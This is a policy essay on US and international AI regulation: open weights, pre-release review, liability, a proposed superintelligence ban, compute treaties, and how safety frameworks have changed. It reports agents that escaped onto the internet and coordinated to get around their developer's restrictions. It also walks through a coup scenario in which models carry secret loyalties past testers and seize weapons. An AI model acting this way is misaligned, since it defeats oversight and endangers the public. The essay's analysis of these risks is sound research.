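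In July 2026 the industry organised in defence of open weights, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed an open letter, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), argues that closed models are not inherently safe either, because people can breach or misuse them. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

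The list of signatories also complicates the charge of regulatory capture. Bolt (2026) accuses the big AI companies of seeking federal regulation to limit open-source competitors in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*. But Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that OpenAI and Google both signed within days. Anthropic did not sign, though it says it opposes a ban. Signing required little of the companies, however, and OpenAI and Google did so only after their absence had become news.

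These arguments don't address the concern about misuse. Howard argues that most people will use powerful models to create and protect, so giving everyone access strengthens defenders more than attackers. This is more plausible for software, where defenders can often fix a flaw soon after finding it, than for a new pathogen, where a vaccine takes months. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risk, but warned that this could change with the next generation.

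The leading developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would protect competition while still allowing safety tests, but it assumes that some models are both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release.

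### Why review might strengthen the government and its allies

A government that reviews models before release may gain power over every developer. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a Just Security essay on the June 2026 executive order, argues that the leading companies gain too. The word "chokepoint" in the title comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use "chokepoint effect" to mean a state's ability to control others' access to crucial points in a network.

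Under the order, the National Security Agency assesses a model's hacking abilities by a classified process and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" that it and the government choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long early access lasts or say when everyone else may use the model. In principle, the government and a few favoured partners could remain the only ones with access indefinitely.

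The White House would thus influence who gets a valuable technology, without asking Congress for new powers. The leading developers would help choose the trusted partners. They would also help design the review, because the order tells agencies to work "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Just Security expects companies confident of their access to officials to prefer this arrangement to detailed legislation. Smaller companies would have to seek favour. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach agencies and position themselves for trusted-partner status.

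Turner Loesel (2026) is more concerned about whoever holds office next. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written a month before the order for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots and similar services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until a model's answers suited the government's ideology, which turned registration into licensing. An American administration might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

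Together, the two essays support this argument:

1. Developers need the government's cooperation, in law or in practice, to release their best models. (Empirical)
2. Officials can decide which models to hold back, and who gets early access, without published criteria or effective review by a court. (Empirical)
3. Present or future officials will use that freedom to reward allies and punish critics. (Empirical, but a prediction)
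4. Companies close to the government gain enough from the arrangement that they won't resist it. (Empirical)
5. Therefore, review before release gives more power to the government and the companies closest to it.

The order creates no licence and invokes no statute that could compel a developer. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), written before the order, Kapoor and Narayanan called voluntary testing before release a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. But a company may cooperate because the government can hurt it in other ways. Lambert and Xu mention that, in the same month as the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

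China's experience is weak evidence of what American officials would do, since Chinese courts offer companies little protection against the state. The American precedents are mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. But terrorism with dynamite, then a new technology, led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance.

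Two events suggest the closeness that Just Security describes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political fund supporting President Trump, though the gift doesn't prove that OpenAI received anything in return. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, company executives and the president signed a "morally binding" commitment on AI safety. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. These terms fit the claim that leading companies gain from partnership with the White House better than the claim that the White House gains control over them.

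Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, shares the complaint that a few executives and officials decide in private, but wants representative, transparent and accountable government, not less government. A statute could publish the criteria for holding a model back, set a deadline and let a developer appeal to a court, which would leave officials much less freedom to favour particular developers. Just Security, however, expects a mandatory version of the current process to entrench the same insiders.

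Loesel would rather keep voluntary testing at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. The center can't veto a release. But Just Security raises concerns about this kind of informal arrangement between officials and a few large companies, and the label "voluntary" doesn't show the public what each side asked of the other.

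### Defence, rules on uses and liability

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. The government would protect whatever an attacker might use a model against, rather than limit who has the model. Someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and officials can track dangerous materials. These defences also work against terrorists who don't use AI.

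The main precedent is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws in programs on a scale no person could match. Defenders have used the same tools to find flaws in their own systems, to which they have better access than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers brought down major websites in the early years and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

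They object to "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands, rather than to all regulation. They want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which appear in American state or EU rules. They think an intervention needs more justification if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. California's SB 53 does fairly well by this test, since a legislature passed it and it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. According to Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review new work, the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. It therefore doesn't count against the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent.

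The two camps are closer on timing than they seem. Sastry and colleagues defend compute controls as a way to delay access, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They disagree on whether such a short delay justifies the controls. That depends partly on whether anyone uses the delay to build resilience. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can act alone to restrict companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this is why restriction tempts governments, and that federal spending on resilience has been disappointing.

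They also concede that open models would make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend promoting such models cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* criticises the reasoning behind their confidence, since a technology whose effects are gradual at first may still differ from earlier ones. Howard's case for patience now looks weaker than theirs. It relied in part on a forecast that gave transformative general AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. By May 2026, as Loesel notes, Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own.

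Howard would regulate what people do with AI. Courts would hold people responsible for misusing a tool, and would hold the toolmaker responsible only if the toolmaker was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks first. Officials would also secure equipment such as DNA printers, which is a smaller job than policing the world's computers.

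Ball agrees that the police should pursue fraudsters, but imagines an AI agent that commits 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law regulated only how AI is used, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer would have little duty to prevent more. Preventive rules on use can also impose paperwork on every business that adopts AI, a much larger group than the developers of frontier models.

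Ball thinks lawsuits against developers would be a bad way to fill this gap. Victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more to blame. In the United States, only about half of the money awarded reaches them, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Judges and juries would also set technical standards one case at a time. And courts might hold developers of open-weight models liable no matter how careful they had been, since a closed model could always have had stronger safeguards.

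### Ball's private regulators

Ball's alternative is to let several private regulators compete under public supervision:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer may choose a body, or stay outside the system.
3. The body audits the developer every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
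4. A certified developer is immune from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that its users cause. It loses this immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

Competition between regulators should keep the cost of compliance down. Start-ups and open-weight developers could use specialised regulators instead of following standards written for the largest companies. But developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. If one company's poorly supervised model causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and its other clients then lose their immunity too. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator that is careless with other clients.

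This threat is less convincing if one body certifies most of the industry, because to carry it out the commission would have to expose every major developer to lawsuits at once. The immunity also means that someone defrauded with the help of a certified model could sue the fraudster, who may be abroad or penniless, but usually not the developer. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

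The proposal reduces the danger of political favouritism without removing it. Ball would confine the commission to judging technical competence and deny it broad rule-making powers, but politicians would still appoint some of its members. The private bodies would need staff who understand frontier models, many of whom would come from the companies they audit. Ball would limit how many come from those companies and might make them sell their shares. Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, 15 months after publishing the proposal, to lead a team on frontier AI policy, according to Ball's own announcement, Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. The move doesn't discredit Ball's earlier work, but it illustrates how few experts there are for any regulator, public or private, to recruit.

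## The case for stricter limits, and the case for rules against concentrated power

Howard, Loesel and other critics expect safety rules to strengthen large companies or officials. Other people think the present rules are too weak. Some of them fear what the next models will be able to do and want governments to stop companies from training them. Others fear that a small group in control of those models could use them to take over a country, and they want rules to prevent that.

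### Why disclosure may be too weak

Under the American state laws, a developer that honestly reports a serious danger can usually continue training. Some harm also happens before release, when the public has nothing to inspect. According to a statement by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had gotten onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents acted against their developer's wishes, so this wasn't misuse, but a company that overlooks what its own agents are doing might also overlook a thief or an employee who directs them.

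Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop if its models became too dangerous, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. Sanders's office argued in September 2026 that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That month the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* But a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so even a sincere promise is hard to keep. A law that binds every company would remove that disadvantage.

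Fines and lawsuits also come after the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes human extinction and a permanent totalitarian regime as disasters from which humanity could never recover. No court could undo either, so supporters of a cap want to stop anyone from building models that could cause them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill has not become law. Sanders had earlier introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). The September bill deals with AI models.

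The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models of late 2026 arguably do that already, so the earlier wording might have outlawed products in daily use.

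The revised bill may outlaw them anyway. It would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists six such traits, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

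Reason objects that the sponsors describe current models as able to hack into computers and automate research, and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. The objection seems correct, though Casar might not see this as a problem. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he says the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. This part of the bill deals directly with misuse, and it goes much further than the state laws, under which a developer need only assess and manage such a capability. It would also apply to users of open-weight models, since anyone who had downloaded a model with a listed trait would possess a banned system.

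Alongside the ban, the bill would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU requires tests and reports. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request.

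The pause would last, with no deadline, until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before deploying a model. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, alter it or disable it, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorization and their assets.

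Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, asked for "a more measured approach". One rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary halt a company's work only if the work posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

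In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A narrow ban would still need a workable definition, which the September bill lacks. Researchers already use AI to write code, and Congress would have to decide how much of that counts as self-improvement.

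### A treaty that counts chips

A pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control it. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such agreements, but the pause would start without them.

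In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors smaller ones down to 10^22. The upper limit is a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, if the usual estimate of 2 × 10^25 is right. People could keep using existing models.

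Under the draft, governments would have to monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This sounds absurdly small beside a commercial data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but it makes sense once one works out how long cheating would take. At 30% of their top speed, 16 chips would reach the limit in:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 2.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about 6.7 years

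A hidden cluster of that size poses little threat, but 1,000 chips would take only about 39 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters too small to stand out in satellite images, which is why the draft relies on tracking the chips themselves.

The draft would also prohibit research that makes training more efficient, because each improvement reduces the number of chips needed by someone breaking the agreement. This is probably its most intrusive part, because algorithm research is harder to inspect than chips and can be done with a laptop or pen and paper. The institute concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

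### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building a less drastic system in stages, starting from existing rules. It borrows from the nuclear regime, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

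The first institution is national regulation. Companies would tell the government about large training runs in advance, and might later need approval to begin them. Auditors would also check data centres for undeclared runs, perhaps by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running secret training. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

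An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to accept the agency's monitors. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

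The fourth institution is a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which would train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. Security is a strong argument for it. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and a company at the third could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. In 2024 no AI company had reached that level. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by large technology companies or a single country. But a late stage of the plan would "fold in remaining projects", leaving the allied countries with one frontier project instead of several competing ones.

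The case for all four institutions rests on the assumption that progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of compute. Belfield says it would weaken if algorithms improved sharply or if developers could spread a training run across many small sites. The nuclear regime also took decades to establish, whereas Sanders and Casar want to pause development at once.

### Why a cap needs so much central control

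A cap on the most dangerous models fails if one capable developer breaks it, whereas a disclosure law that one company ignores still does some good because the public learns about the others. Regulators enforcing a cap must therefore be able to find and stop everyone who could train a prohibited model. As chips and algorithms improve, more developers can train one, and regulators must either monitor smaller computers or accept more risk.

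This requires the powers that worry critics of regulation. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that political appointees would decide which systems may proceed and which features developers must remove. The bill makes the department a cabinet agency, whose head the president can normally dismiss. Its board of experts would offer independent advice but couldn't overrule the secretary.

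A treaty has a stronger check, because rival governments would inspect each other. Belfield's chip audits would also limit how much officials learn about private work. But these measures mainly protect against spying and cheating, and do less to protect a company if an official refuses its application for political reasons.

The best answer to the worry about concentrated power is that a total ban on superintelligence would leave nobody with it to use against others, including the officials who enforce the ban. This protection would disappear if governments exempted their own laboratories. Belfield's partnership also lacks it, because the partnership's managers would control the most capable models. Both plans rely on chip controls and inspections, but the partnership carries a much greater risk of a seizure of power.

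### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that AI could be used to carry out a coup. They think a coup is most likely to come from the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

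Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their jobs instead, and a leader could make it loyal to one person, which Davidson and colleagues call "singular" loyalty. If an army replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous weapons that obeyed the president above the law, nobody in the chain of command could refuse an illegal order. A president could demand this loyalty openly, for example in the name of efficiency or security.

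Their second mechanism is hidden loyalty. An AI system might seem to obey the law and its users while it secretly served whoever had arranged its training. A coup by a company's chief executive could then proceed as follows:

1. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. The executive orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. No human employee sees the order.
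3. Those models design their successors and pass the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces buy the later models. Their tests miss the loyalty because the company's technology is far ahead of the testers'.
5. Once the models control enough weapons, they take power on the executive's behalf. They may not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units stayed out.

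Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a cue makes them follow a hidden instruction. This supports the second step, but it would be much harder to create a loyalty that survives several generations of models and takes effect at the right moment for a coup. The fifth step also depends on the armed forces. If they keep people in control of most weapons, or buy from several unrelated suppliers, a disloyal model could seize fewer weapons.

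The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the best models to themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use millions of copies to plan strategy, design weapons and break into military systems. Exclusive access also makes the other two mechanisms easier, since the same models could help hide an AI system's loyalty or help a president decide which safeguards to dismantle first. An elected leader could use such help to weaken courts and opponents gradually, without soldiers. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists this gradual route as one of three routes to power, alongside a military coup and a private group building its own armed forces.

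A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* links this danger to loss of control. Anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems with weapons and can't easily use other people to watch them. If those systems have aims of their own, the plotter has made it easier for them to take over.

### Rules against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against coups into their models and government contracts. Auditors would check the models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. Security measures would apply to senior executives as well as outsiders, so that no chief executive could secretly obtain a copy of a model without its safeguards. Developers would also share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no faction had capabilities the others could not match.

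They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and set clear principles for how officials may use it. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Legislatures would need their own technical experts, because a president's appointees might be poor judges of a threat from the president.

These rules rely on self-restraint by the people who might seize power. A president who plans to stay in office illegally is unlikely to enforce a principle on the partisan use of AI. The rules would help most if they took effect before anyone had the power to ignore them, and if courts, legislatures and rival companies could all see a violation.

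### One project or several

If several companies have similar models, none can easily overpower the rest, and each can help the government examine the others' work. A single national project would remove those rivals. Forethought's 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares these options on three grounds.

A merger would end the race between American AI companies, which tempts them to cut corners, but it might alarm China into racing harder. A single project might be better protected against spies, though it would be a more valuable target, and a government could instead impose strict security on several companies. The essay finds the effects on racing and security uncertain. It is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because it would remove rivals and leave fewer people able to object. The essay tentatively concludes that a merger is a bad idea.

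Forethought's view conflicts with that of Belfield, who expects allied governments to share control of the joint project and so restrain one another. Shared control would offer some protection if each ally had its own copy of the model and its own inspectors. But if the weights and most of the chips stayed in the United States, an American president could shut the other members out, and they could do little about it.

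The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, would act earlier, through competition policy. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023) it suggests separating the ownership of cloud computing from the development of models. A cloud company can compete with the start-ups that rent its chips, and can favour its own models or those of its partners. If the two businesses were separated, it would have no model of its own to favour. Competition authorities can also stop a large company from buying a promising rival or binding it to an exclusive contract.

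Such remedies suit the ordinary kind of concentration, in which a few firms come to dominate the economy. They could also help prevent a coup, because a government can't buy from several independent suppliers unless several exist. But they don't affect what happens inside a company. The chief executive of one of six equal firms could still order staff to build a hidden loyalty into its AI. Having more developers also means there are more sets of weights to steal and more places where safeguards may fail, which is why people who worry mainly about terrorists often prefer fewer developers.

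### Safety duties that help and safety duties that hurt

Some legal duties written for other reasons would make a coup harder. New York's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use will help because, in the executive's coup, the decisive steps happen before anything reaches a customer. Illinois's yearly audits will bring an outsider into the company.

Both states would need to widen these duties to catch a plot. The reports cover catastrophic risk, and a bloodless takeover might not meet its legal definition. The Illinois auditor need not look for hidden loyalties unless the company's framework mentions them. The duty to report a model that deceives its developer might not help either, because if the chief executive had ordered the hidden loyalty, the model would deceive everyone except the chief executive.

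Whistleblower protection is a good defence as long as people do the work. An engineer whose boss asks them to plant a hidden instruction can refuse and report it. Once AI systems do most of the research, there may be no engineer in a position to do so. A law could require companies to keep people in certain posts, or to store records of the instructions given to the AI systems doing research where an outside auditor can read them.

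Other safety measures increase the danger of concentrated power. Anderljung and colleagues recommend withholding a model that could help terrorists, which is sensible against misuse by outsiders but gives the developer's leaders exclusive access. Classified reviews and the "trusted partners" of the June 2026 executive order have a similar effect.

Publishing the weights would end exclusive access to the model but would also give terrorists access to it. Davidson and colleagues propose instead sharing it with several institutions that have reason to distrust each other, such as Congress, independent evaluators and more than one government department, though each new holder makes a leak more likely. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators could test it for the capabilities and behavior that matter for a coup, such as hacking and obedience to unlawful orders, without receiving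 its biological knowledge.

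## Have the rules changed what AI companies do?

People who think disclosure laws are too weak and people who think they are a burden both assume that companies respond to them. A company might only publish a document, or it might also change how it tests, secures and releases its models, which may or may not prevent harm. Most of the evidence so far is about the documents, because outsiders can read them.

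### What companies promised before the law required it

Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), an archive and analysis of safety frameworks, shows that companies began writing these frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, a larger group of companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. By the end of February 2025, twelve companies had published one, although xAI's was a draft. The EU's Code of Practice appeared more than four months later, and California's SB 53 became law in September. The AI Act was already in force, however, so some companies may have been preparing for it.

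In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list six companies that made the promise in Seoul but had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. They scored the other twelve from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may" do something.

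| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Finding risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
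| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best answer to every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' answers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The strongest examples are in governance. Anthropic, for example, describes a role much like a chief risk officer's, while the median score for having one is zero. Among technical commitments, Anthropic earned full marks for specifying how often it would test its models, and OpenAI earned 90% for explaining how its testers would draw out a model's full abilities.

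The weakest area is the analysis of risk. No company states what probability of disaster it would accept, and none sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that may get through. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Descriptions of security vary most. Amazon scored 74% for almost three pages of detail, while xAI and Naver scored zero.

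These marks measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a report on the model. Another company may do more than it writes down. Low marks are also unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

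The wording matters more now that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. For example, xAI's framework said the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances, which seems hard to violate because "may" does not require the company to act.

### Changes that companies did not announce

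A company can also rewrite its framework. Zhu collected 43 versions from the twelve developers, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had revised their frameworks, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of the revisions. For each change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn about it from the company's own account, such as a changelog or a blog post.

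A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Rewording doesn't count. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of them, named the general subject of another 134 without saying how the commitment had changed, and left out 118. This gives two rates of silence:

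strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

OpenAI, for instance, had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The next version of its policy kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and the twelve-item changelog did not list this change. Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous capability as speeding up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. This change counts as silent only on the strict standard.

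Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, those 230 make up about 48% of all material changes, so the frameworks gained commitments while many existing ones became weaker. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

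On the strict standard, companies were silent about roughly 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore left out both kinds of change about equally often, but they were vaguer about the weakenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide them, since the people who write a changelog may simply be keen to promote new measures.

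A Claude model did the first round of coding behind these numbers, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Claude models also did the repeat coding that tested the results, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the eight revisions with an account are to Anthropic's own framework. On whether a company had announced a change, agreement between Zhu and two further Claude models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were between "clearly" and "partly" announced. A review of disputed rows lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore looks more robust, though it is 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

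When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A company can meet both duties with a paragraph saying that it has made its safeguards more flexible, without naming the safeguards. Readers would still have to compare the versions line by line to identify them. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it makes the framework stricter or looser.

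A marked-up copy showing every edit would do most of this. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, beginning in May 2025, four months before SB 53 became law. Zhu checked one and found that it marked all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, in February 2026, which dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It explained at length why it dropped that promise, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

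The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions from before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. This comparison is a poor test of the law because the two groups contain different companies. Of the two companies in both groups, Google DeepMind's rate fell from 75% to 48% and Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. The later figures also leave out four revisions for which Anthropic published marked-up copies.

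The law seems to have changed the wording of some commitments, sometimes for the worse. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in the EU's Code, and said it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". In June xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which echoes the language of EU law. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to make the promise vaguer. But 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them before SB 53, and 72% did afterwards, so there is no sign that the law sped up the trend.

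### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Comparing documents can't show whether a company keeps its promises. Outside evaluators can check some of those promises, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. A few could examine a model before release or read internal documents. They worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested, when, and what they published. Evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

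This gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company. Financial auditors have a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its income from a few large clients. A single test also goes out of date quickly, because companies often update their systems without inviting evaluators back.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Auditors at the lowest level, which was the best practice when they wrote, rely heavily on what the company tells them. Those at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market for audits. Their claim that auditors depend on developers is still credible, since it describes a weakness in their own field.

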